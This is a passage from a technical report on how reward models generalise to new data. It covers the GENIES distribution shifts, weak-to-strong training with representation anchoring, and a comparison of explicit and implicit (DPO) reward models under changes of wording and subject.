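The energy score is high when both answers get low rewards. A random pair with translated answers had a higher energy score than a random English pair about 73% of the time. For pairs with translated prompts, the figure was about 63%, and guessing would give 50%. These weak results are understandable because Bradley–Terry training depends only on the difference between two rewards, so it doesn't force unfamiliar text to get low rewards.

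### Extreme shifts and probing shifts

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 distribution shifts, each with a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. Most of the datasets contain text that ChatGPT wrote, and nearly all pair a clearly good response with a clearly bad one. The team mainly used LLaMA-30B, a 2023 language model, and turned it into a reward model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

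Six of the eight categories are "extreme" shifts, which move the model to a very different skill, language, context or level of difficulty. The other two are "probing" shifts, designed to catch particular mistakes, such as favouring human misconceptions or long answers.

The reward models did surprisingly well on the extreme shifts. After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. Clymer and colleagues divide each such accuracy by the accuracy the same model reaches after training on up to 650 examples of the target task, and call the ratio elicitation. Elicitation was 87% here, so the model came fairly close to the accuracy it reached when trained on history questions.

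Models with the same kinds of source training did much worse on many probing tests:

| Source | Probing test | Accuracy | Accuracy of the low-perplexity choice | Accuracy after training on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 14% | 100% |
| Visual-pattern puzzles | Trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Python code | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
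| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Python code | Common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Visual-pattern puzzles | Temptations to repeat a user's mistake | 94% | 52% | 97% |

The last column shows that the model could do all six tasks, but it had not learned from its source data that the better answer is the one that follows the instruction.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, and the table's fourth column gives the accuracy of always picking the answer with lower perplexity. Across the shifts, this rule's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the reward model's accuracy. The reward model picked the lower-perplexity answer on 70% of the target examples and the correct answer on only 66%.

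Clymer and colleagues found that how much the reward models relied on low perplexity was only weakly correlated (0.2) with how well it worked on the data they were trained on. The correlation should have been stronger if the models had learned low perplexity as a spurious feature. The researchers suggest instead that pretrained models more readily pick up features that are common in their pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, though they call their evidence for this weak.

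Answer length behaved more like a classic spurious feature. The preferred answer was always the shorter one in one source dataset and always the longer one in the target dataset. Judging from the published scores, the LoRA model's accuracy on the target was close to zero. The error persisted even when 10% of the training examples came from the target dataset, but on a test of sycophancy, about six target examples out of 650 were enough to raise accuracy sharply.

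Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. A developer who tested only on extreme shifts would therefore have seen steady progress.

Clymer and colleagues built a benchmark of 15 difficult distribution shifts and used it to compare seven interventions. The second column below gives accuracy when training and test examples come from the same dataset. The third column gives the improvement over the low-perplexity rule on new data, as a share of what the model could achieve if trained on the target data. The highest possible improvement was about 48%.

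| Intervention | ID accuracy | Improvement on new data |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 94% | 4% |
| Mass mean shift, which compares average activations for good and bad answers | 86% | 12% |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic, which does this with "yes" and "no" added to the text | 85% | 9% |
| Linear artificial tomography, which reads the model's hidden states (better of two versions) | 84% | 9% |
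| Prompt tuning, which trains only a prefix to the input | 84% | −1% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 61% | 1% |
| Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a "truth" direction without labels | 53% | 4% |

The intervention with the highest in-distribution accuracy performed only a third as well on new data as mass mean shift. But the differences between interventions are small compared with the 48% that was possible, and even mass mean shift did little or no better than guessing on 6 of the 15 shifts. The shifts were also chosen because ordinary fine-tuning failed on them, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage.

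### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

The GENIES tests used clear-cut and partly artificial answers. Le and colleagues used existing preference datasets in a set-up called weak-to-strong generalisation, where a small model labels data for a larger one. The small model stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

The team used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, called Anthropic Helpful) and three about harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and Anthropic Harmless). They split each training set in half, trained a weak teacher with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters on the original labels of one half, and used its probabilities to label the other half. They then trained a strong student with 8 billion parameters on these probabilities and tested it on held-out pairs from its own source and on the other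 two datasets in the same category. They did this with both Llama and Qwen models.

Let $A_w(S,E)$ be the accuracy on dataset $E$ of a weak teacher trained on source $S$, and $A_m(S,E)$ the accuracy of its student. Le and colleagues define three measures for a source $S$ and a new dataset $T$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG)} &= A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)\\
\text{Absolute OOD gain (AOG)} &= A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)\\
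\text{Net transfer score (NTS)} &= \text{AOG} - \max\big(0,\ A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The net transfer score subtracts any loss on the source from the gain on the new data. Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful show the difference that this makes:

| | HelpSteer3 (ID) | Anthropic Helpful (OOD) | WRG | AOG | NTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | | | |
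| Student, plain training | 75.7% | 54.4% | +1.7 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Student, SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | −15.7 | +10.0 | −5.7 |

In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer's preference label, and the weak model makes the final choice. Its student has the worst net transfer score in the table but the highest accuracy on Anthropic Helpful. The score is a fair summary for someone who needs both kinds of judgment, but someone who only needs judgments like those in Anthropic Helpful would do better with the SEAM student.

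These measures compare a student only with its teacher, so a positive score doesn't mean the student is good. The plainly trained student gained on both datasets but was only 4.4 points better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful.

### Most of the gap remains with correct labels

To see how much better the students could have been, Le and colleagues trained the same strong models on the datasets' original labels, taken as correct. The ceiling for each test set is the score of the strong model trained on the original labels from that dataset. Plain students scored on average 1.01 points below the ceiling on their own source and 6.37 points below it on the other datasets.

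An OOD gap of this kind has two parts. Let $m_S^{\text{gt}}$ be the strong model trained on correct labels from source $S$, and $m_T^{\text{gt}}$ the one trained on correct labels from the new dataset. Then

$$A(m_T^{\text{gt}},T) - A(m_S,T) = \underbrace{A(m_T^{\text{gt}},T) - A(m_S^{\text{gt}},T)}_{\text{data from another source}} + \underbrace{A(m_S^{\text{gt}},T) - A(m_S,T)}_{\text{weak labels}}.$$

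On average, 5.22 points of the plain students' OOD gap were due to the other source and 1.15 to weak labels. More than four fifths of the gap would therefore have remained if every training label had been correct.

The average conceals large differences between datasets. These are the accuracies of the strong Llama models trained on correct labels:

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
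|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | **79.3%** | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | **72.6%** | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | **77.3%** |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | **72.5%** | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | **89.3%** | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | **91.1%** |

Each column compares models on the same test. On all three helpfulness tests, the model trained on the same source did best. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained on the same source did worst, 7 points behind the model trained on RAIL, and the Qwen models gave the same result. Across both families, models trained on another source scored an average of 8.4 points lower than the same-source model for helpfulness and 2.0 points lower for harmlessness. The harmlessness average is reduced by PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on other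 sources did better.

The tables also show that comparing a model's ID accuracy directly with its OOD accuracy can mislead. The model trained on Anthropic Harmless scores 20 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than on its own held-out pairs, probably just because the PKU-SafeRLHF test pairs are easier.

The three helpfulness datasets differ in many ways. The preferred answers average 389 tokens (word pieces) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labelled both, while UltraFeedback takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings. In all three, the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs, so opposite preferences about length can't explain the poor transfer. Le and colleagues do not claim to know which difference matters.

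*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why some sources transfer better. In its theory, good accuracy on new data requires training comparisons that cover the comparisons that matter in the test, which the paper calls connectivity, and a reward model that learns large differences between the scores of better and worse answers. Among reward models tested on UltraFeedback, the one trained on SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit, had the best connectivity, but the one trained on UltraFeedback itself was the most accurate because its score differences were much larger. Connectivity helped explain variation in accuracy that score differences alone did not.

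### Interventions compared on one source

Le and colleagues' own method, representation anchoring, responds to the worry about feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues raised for image classifiers. During training, it keeps the student's internal representation of each answer close to that of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. If $h_t$ is the student's list of $d$ numbers for the $t$-th token of an answer in the last layer, and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model's, the penalty for an answer with $n$ tokens is

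$$D = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

Training adds this penalty for both answers, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the usual preference loss. The frozen copy is not needed after training, so the finished reward model needs no extra compute to run.

The team compared anchoring with four simpler ways of limiting what fine-tuning changes:

- Early stopping keeps the version of the student that does best on validation data from the source.
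- Weight interpolation shrinks the update that fine-tuning made to the pretrained weights, in this case to 75% of its size.
- L2-SP penalises the distance of the weights from their pretrained values.
- A smaller LoRA rank (8 instead of 16) gives the student fewer trainable weights.

All used Llama models with HelpSteer3 as the source. The table gives the change in accuracy from plain training, in percentage points, so the last two columns show relative robustness.

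| Intervention | HelpSteer3 (ID) | Anthropic Helpful (OOD) | UltraFeedback (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | +0.8 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| Weight interpolation | −0.3 | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| L2-SP | +1.0 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| Smaller LoRA rank | −0.2 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Anchoring | +1.9 | +6.7 | +3.1 |

Early stopping, L2-SP and anchoring improved both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Weight interpolation and the smaller rank improved only out-of-distribution accuracy. Their drops in in-distribution accuracy are too small to mean much, since results typically varied by 0.2 to 0.8 points between random seeds. L2-SP's results depended on the strength of its penalty. A weaker penalty gave gains of 4.7 points on Anthropic Helpful and 2.8 points on UltraFeedback, closer to those from anchoring.

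On this source, any of the five could have improved accuracy on new data. In the same comparison with Qwen models, however, early stopping, interpolation and the smaller rank all lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Anchoring raised it by 3.4 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.5 on UltraFeedback, but lowered it by 2.6 on Anthropic Helpful.

The anchored Qwen student beat its teacher by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3, but this in-distribution gain did not transfer to Anthropic Helpful, where its net transfer score was −2.61. Other anchoring strengths and layers did not fix this. Weak labels do not fully explain the failure, because the strong Qwen model trained on correct labels also did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small teacher (58.4% against 59.4%).

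Weight interpolation worked much worse for the Llama reward model than for CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues got their best CLIP results near the midpoint between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. When Le and colleagues kept half of the fine-tuning update to the reward model, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell from 75.7% to about 57%, and with a quarter of the update it was about 52%. A likely reason is that interpolation mixes the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one, and while zero-shot CLIP is already a good classifier, a pretrained language model with a new final layer ranks answers little better than chance.

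There is fairly good evidence that anchoring works by preserving useful features. Le and colleagues froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and trained a linear classifier on each one's representations. The classifier scored 75.2% on HelpSteer3 and 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful with the anchored student's representations, compared with 71.1% and 55.1% with the plain student's. But staying close to the pretrained model is not enough. The strongest penalty changed the representations least but gave lower accuracy than the weakest one tested, and an even weaker penalty may be best.

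Averaged over all sources and both model families, the benefits of anchoring are smaller than in the Llama comparison:

| Training | ID gap to ceiling | OOD gap to ceiling | Part of OOD gap due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| With a term that rewards confident predictions | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| Anchoring | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

Anchoring closed the ID gap and removed most of the loss from weak labels, but it shrank the average OOD gap by less than a point. The other 5.22 points of that gap are the same in every row because they come from the strong models trained on correct labels. Anchoring might also help a model that learns from correct labels, so the gap could fall below 5.22 points.

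The gains carried over to a small best-of-4 test on UltraFeedback. The plain Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four answers 45.2% of the time, and the anchored one picked it 48.9% of the time. A plain student trained on UltraFeedback picked it 53.6% of the time.

### Prompts that change which answer is best

Each pair in Le and colleagues' datasets has one preferred answer, whatever the user might want. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models and prompted judges adjust to the request in the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. In one task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request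 for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

Under this design, a reward model gains no advantage from scoring the general quality of an answer without regard to the prompt. If it ranked the four answers in the same order for every prompt, its pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50%, because each pair appears twice, once with each answer preferred. It would pick the right answer out of four exactly 25% of the time.

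The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. The best score for picking one answer out of four was 49.27%, from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank all four answers. The two models were almost equally accurate on both measures, but the reward model ranked answers more consistently. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt twice without changing its meaning, the reward model gave the same ranking all three times in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for the prompted model.

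These scores show that the evaluators take some account of the prompt, but far from enough. However, language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks, so some of the 30-point shortfall may come from prompts that don't clearly favour the intended answer.

### No published trend across many reward models

RMGAP reports each evaluator's accuracy on new data but not on held-out data from its own training source, so its results can't be used to fit a linear trend between the two. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted such a trend across many reward models, the way Miller and colleagues did for image classifiers. The closest studies compare one benchmark with another.

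*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, the most widely used reward-model benchmark, and is built mostly from previously unpublished prompts. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on RewardBench, partly because they had to pick the best of four answers instead of two. The lower average does not show whether the same models still scored highest.

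*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. RewardBench scores correlated positively with scores on the newer benchmarks overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, the other scores did not consistently improve. The smallest model introduced in the paper scores 85.2% on RewardBench, 8 points below an older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, but it beats that model on five of the six other benchmarks in the paper's main comparison, by 10 points on one of them. It was trained on new and more carefully selected preference data, which may explain why it departs from the trend.

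A trend can be clear across a wide range of models but weak among the best, as the tumour classifiers showed. Neither study tests whether held-out accuracy predicts performance on new data, because RewardBench is not a held-out sample of the data that these models learned from. Both axes therefore show accuracy on data from other sources. The models are also closely related, since 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench share a base model, directly or indirectly, or learned from very similar data.

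The table gives the Pearson correlation between models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on each new dataset. This is a rough calculation made for this report, not by Le and colleagues, using the accuracies they published as ordinary percentages. Each source has 12 models, six from each of two families: a teacher, a ceiling model and four students. The last column leaves out the two SEAM students, whose ID accuracy is often far below that of the others.

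| Source | New dataset | All 12 models | Without SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | −0.54 | 0.17 |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | −0.35 | 0.36 |
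| Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | −0.09 | 0.69 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| RAIL | Anthropic Harmless | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RAIL | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Median** | | **0.33** | **0.50** |

The two SEAM students produce the −0.54 in the first row, because each is the worst in its family on HelpSteer3 and the best on Anthropic Helpful. They also produce most of the 0.95 for RAIL, because there each is the worst on both datasets. Without them, every correlation is positive, but a correlation of 0.50 means that ID accuracy accounts for only a quarter of the variation in OOD accuracy. In most of the image trends, it accounted for well over 90%.

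Even the column without SEAM is weak evidence against a linear trend. Its ten models span only 3 to 7 points of ID accuracy on any one source, and a narrow range makes any trend harder to see. The ImageNet models in Mania and Sra's analysis spanned 62 points. With ten independent models, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. These models are not independent, since three of the students in each family learned directly from their teacher's labels or with its help. Several of the anchored students' accuracies are also inconsistent with the gains published in the same paper, by up to 0.9 points.

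Among models trained on Anthropic Harmless without SEAM, the Llama and Qwen groups have almost the same average ID accuracy (72.5% and 72.6%), but on RAIL the Llama models average 88.9% and the Qwen models 84.0%. If this held for more models, each family of base models might have its own trend, as pretrained and newly trained networks did on the camera-trap photos. A single line fitted to all reward models would then predict poorly, even if each family followed its own line closely.

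Testing this would require training dozens of reward models on one preference dataset, varying the base model, size and length of training so that ID accuracy ranges from near 50% to the best available. Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle, since all of Le and colleagues' experiments together took about 2,400 GPU-hours on workstation graphics cards.

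## Two kinds of reward model with similar held-out accuracy and different robustness

Reward models may follow separate trends even when they share a base model. A developer can turn the same language model into a reward model in two ways, and the two versions can fit the same preference data equally well. In several experiments, they also performed about equally well on held-out pairs but differently on new data.

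### Explicit and implicit rewards

The usual kind is called an explicit reward model. The language model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and condenses them into a list of numbers $h_{x,y}$, its hidden state after the last token. The added final layer is a list of weights $u$ of the same length, and the reward is

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = \langle u,\ h_{x,y}\rangle.$$

An implicit reward model has no added layer. Its score comes from the probability that the language model itself gives to the answer:

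$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes an answer three times as likely, the answer's reward is $0.1 \times \ln 3 = 0.11$. If training makes the answer a third as likely, its reward is −0.11.

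The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a policy earns a reward $r$ for its answers but pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives the implicit reward plus $\beta\ln Z(x)$. That extra term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. DPO puts the implicit reward into the same Bradley–Terry loss that explicit models use. The developer ends up with a trained policy that can also score answers, and never has to build a separate reward model.

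### Nine matched pairs

Lin, Seto and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on each of three preference datasets, starting from each of three language models (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*). They tested every reward model on held-out pairs from the same source as its training data and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

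| Language model | Training data | ID, explicit | ID, implicit | OOD, explicit | OOD, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
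| Mistral 7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |
| **Average** | | **76.6** | **76.7** | **66.3** | **63.5** |

The explicit and implicit reward models have almost identical average accuracy in-distribution, but the explicit model is more accurate on new data in all nine rows. In the published version, the explicit model is ahead in 52.4% of individual comparisons in-distribution and 95.2% out-of-distribution. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

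In four of the nine rows, the implicit model had the higher held-out accuracy but scored 1 to 3 points lower than the explicit model on new data. For Gemma 7B trained on Arena, the one-point gap is smaller than the variation between seeds, so that result is uncertain. The implicit model also did better on some individual datasets. With Gemma 2B trained on Arena, it was about a point better than the explicit model on two of the five new datasets, and it scored 60.1% on RewardBench against 56.3%.

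Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately. They tested one pair of reward models, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, on summaries of news articles. They tested another pair on new answers by Llama 3 models to UltraFeedback prompts. The explicit model in each pair did better. An explicit model's labels were also more useful for training a policy. After two further rounds of training, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

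The result does not hold on every benchmark. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors, compared pairs of implicit and explicit models, with both models in each pair trained on the same preference dataset. The implicit model scored higher for all four datasets used, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. The 2024 evidence therefore left unclear what kind of new data puts implicit models at a disadvantage, and why.

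### "Certainly" instead of "yes"

Razin and colleagues suspected that implicit models depend too much on the exact words of an answer, and ran a simple test. Each prompt asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. The team wrote four preferred answers agreeing with the statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones disagreeing, such as "My judgement: never". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts with these answers, then tested the models on the original answers and on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

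| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

These figures are averages over four language models and three seeds. An ordinary held-out test, with new prompts and the familiar answers, would have shown no difference between the two kinds of reward model. The implicit model's 2% accuracy on the paraphrases is far worse than guessing, which means it consistently ranked them in the wrong order.

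The test is tiny and artificial, and few real preference datasets reuse eight answers. It is useful mainly because only the wording could have caused the failure.

### How one training step changes other rewards

To explain the failure, Razin and colleagues worked out how a single training step on one pair, $(x, y^+, y^-)$, changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed, so that training changes only the last layer. For an explicit model with learning rate $\eta$, the change is

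$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\ h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle,$$

where $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair badly. The new answer's reward rises if its hidden state is more like that of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The words matter only through the hidden states. Since a pretrained model tends to represent "yes" and "certainly" similarly, training on one also raises the other.

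For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two hidden states just before the tokens, multiplied by a coefficient $\rho$. Contributions from the preferred answer count positively and those from the rejected answer negatively. Write $a$ for the new answer's token, $b$ for the training answer's token, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the model's next-token probabilities at those two places. Then

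$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p_B(a) - p_A(b) + \sum_v p_A(v)\,p_B(v).$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. $\rho$ is positive when the tokens match and tends to be negative when they differ but each would have been a likely word in the other's place, as with synonyms.

In an invented example with one-word answers, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "certainly" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. One training step on the same prompt uses "yes" as the preferred answer and "no" as the rejected one. For the explicit model, we assume that the hidden states differ along a single direction, with values of 1, 0.9, −1 and −0.9 for "yes", "certainly", "no" and "nope", respectively. The last two columns leave out common factors, so only the signs and proportions within each column matter.

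| Answer | $\rho$ with "yes" | $\rho$ with "no" | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| certainly | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| no | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| nope | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The explicit model now scores "certainly" higher than "nope", though it wasn't trained on either word. The implicit model has lowered its scores for both words by the same amount, so the difference between them hasn't changed. Both scores fell because probabilities must add up to one and "yes" gained more probability than "no" lost.

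This would explain 50% accuracy on the paraphrases, but not 2%. Accuracy was probably lower because the real answers had several words and opened differently for agreement and disagreement. Where the model predicts an agreeing word, training makes "yes" more probable and its synonyms less so. Where it predicts a disagreeing word, training makes "no" less probable and its synonyms more so. A paraphrase of a preferred answer can therefore lose reward while a paraphrase of a rejected answer gains it.

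### Theorem 2 and its limits

Theorem 2 in the same paper turns the one-word case into a proof. It makes three main assumptions:

- The hidden states are fixed. Training changes only the weights $u$ of the explicit model, or the implicit model's unembedding matrix, which turns hidden states into next-token scores and has one row per token.
- Every answer in the training set is a single token.
- Both kinds of model are able to rank every training pair correctly.

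If the learning rate is small enough, both models reach 100% accuracy on the training set. On any test set whose answers are single tokens that never appeared as training answers, the implicit model is exactly 50% accurate throughout training. This is because training never changes the matrix rows of tokens outside the training answers, so the difference between the rewards of two such tokens stays at its starting value of zero. Every test pair is therefore a tie, which counts as half correct.

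The guarantee for the explicit model depends on the hidden states. Let $u^*$ be the shortest list of weights that separates every training pair by at least one point:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \langle u,\ h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\rangle \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training pair}$$

After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks at least every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. That could be very few pairs if the hidden states for "certainly" and "yes" aren't close together. Razin and colleagues measured how many pairs $u^*$ ranks correctly on their paraphrases, using the language models before training. It ranked all of the pairs correctly with instruction-tuned models and about 97% with the others.

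The theorem doesn't cover most of what happens in practice, because developers usually train the whole network, which changes the hidden states, and real answers are long and share many common words with the training answers. It also doesn't cover familiar answers to new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li (2025) that implicit models can generalise well in that case, which is consistent with the perfect scores on the original wording. Experiments are needed to show whether the mechanism matters for ordinary reward models.

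### Mathematics and general chat

Razin and colleagues trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as both kinds of reward model. They updated the whole network and checked that the two kinds fitted the training data about equally well. They trained one set of models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and the other on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs about general topics.

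They also tested a third design, in which the language model reads the answer followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the reward is the probability of "Yes". This design is close to a fine-tuned AI judge. In theory, its rewards depend mainly on hidden states, as an explicit model's do.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Probability of "Yes" | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
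| RewardMATH | Change of wording | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Change of subject | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Change of wording | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Change of subject | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |

The difference is clearest in the mathematics models. The explicit and implicit models had held-out accuracies a tenth of a point apart, but when the wording changed, the explicit model was almost perfect and the implicit one was close to chance. When the subject changed, both were close to chance.

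"Change of wording" describes the mathematics test only loosely, though, because its 200 pairs, taken from the mathematics part of RewardBench, use different problems rather than paraphrases. According to *RewardBench* (2024), each pair sets a reference solution against a wrong one written by a language model. The right and wrong answers therefore come from different writers, and a reward model's accuracy could rise or fall a lot if it reacts to their style.

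For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the same 200 pairs were a change of subject. The order was reversed, with the implicit models scoring 73.7% and the explicit models 51.3%. Which kind does better on this test therefore depends on the training data.

The average for a change of subject after mathematics training covers five tests. Four are versions of one UltraFeedback test set (original, paraphrased, French and Spanish), and both kinds of model scored below 50% on all four. The fifth is computer code, where the implicit models scored 74.0% and the explicit ones 60.4%. Implicit models also did better on code after training on UltraFeedback, by 83.0% to 75.4%. Their advantage on code might help explain the opposite result on *RM-Bench*, where code and mathematics are two of the four subjects, but nobody seems to have tested that. Razin and colleagues do not explain why implicit models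 sometimes do better on new subjects.

For general chat, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The team read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. The explicit model was more accurate on the paraphrases in all 18 comparisons (six language models with three seeds each), but it was also more accurate on the original held-out pairs in all 18. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both kinds, 6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones. Translation lowered it by about 10 points for explicit models and about 3 for implicit ones. Judged by the size of the drop, the implicit models were no less robust here.

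Razin and colleagues attribute the lower held-out accuracy to the same mechanism, since a held-out answer to an everyday question is also worded in a new way. That is plausible, but their gap was 10.6 points, much larger than the gaps of 2.7, 2.6 and −0.1 points that Lin and colleagues had found on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs rather than 2,000. A larger training set leaves fewer words unseen, so the gap may shrink as the data grow.

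### Other explanations for the gap

Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because raising the reward of a correct answer means making the language model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. It can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without multiplying the total probability of correct answers by more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that factor is about 148. A model that writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to recognise correct answers reliably while still writing one less than once in six million attempts.

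They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. But the implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write them.

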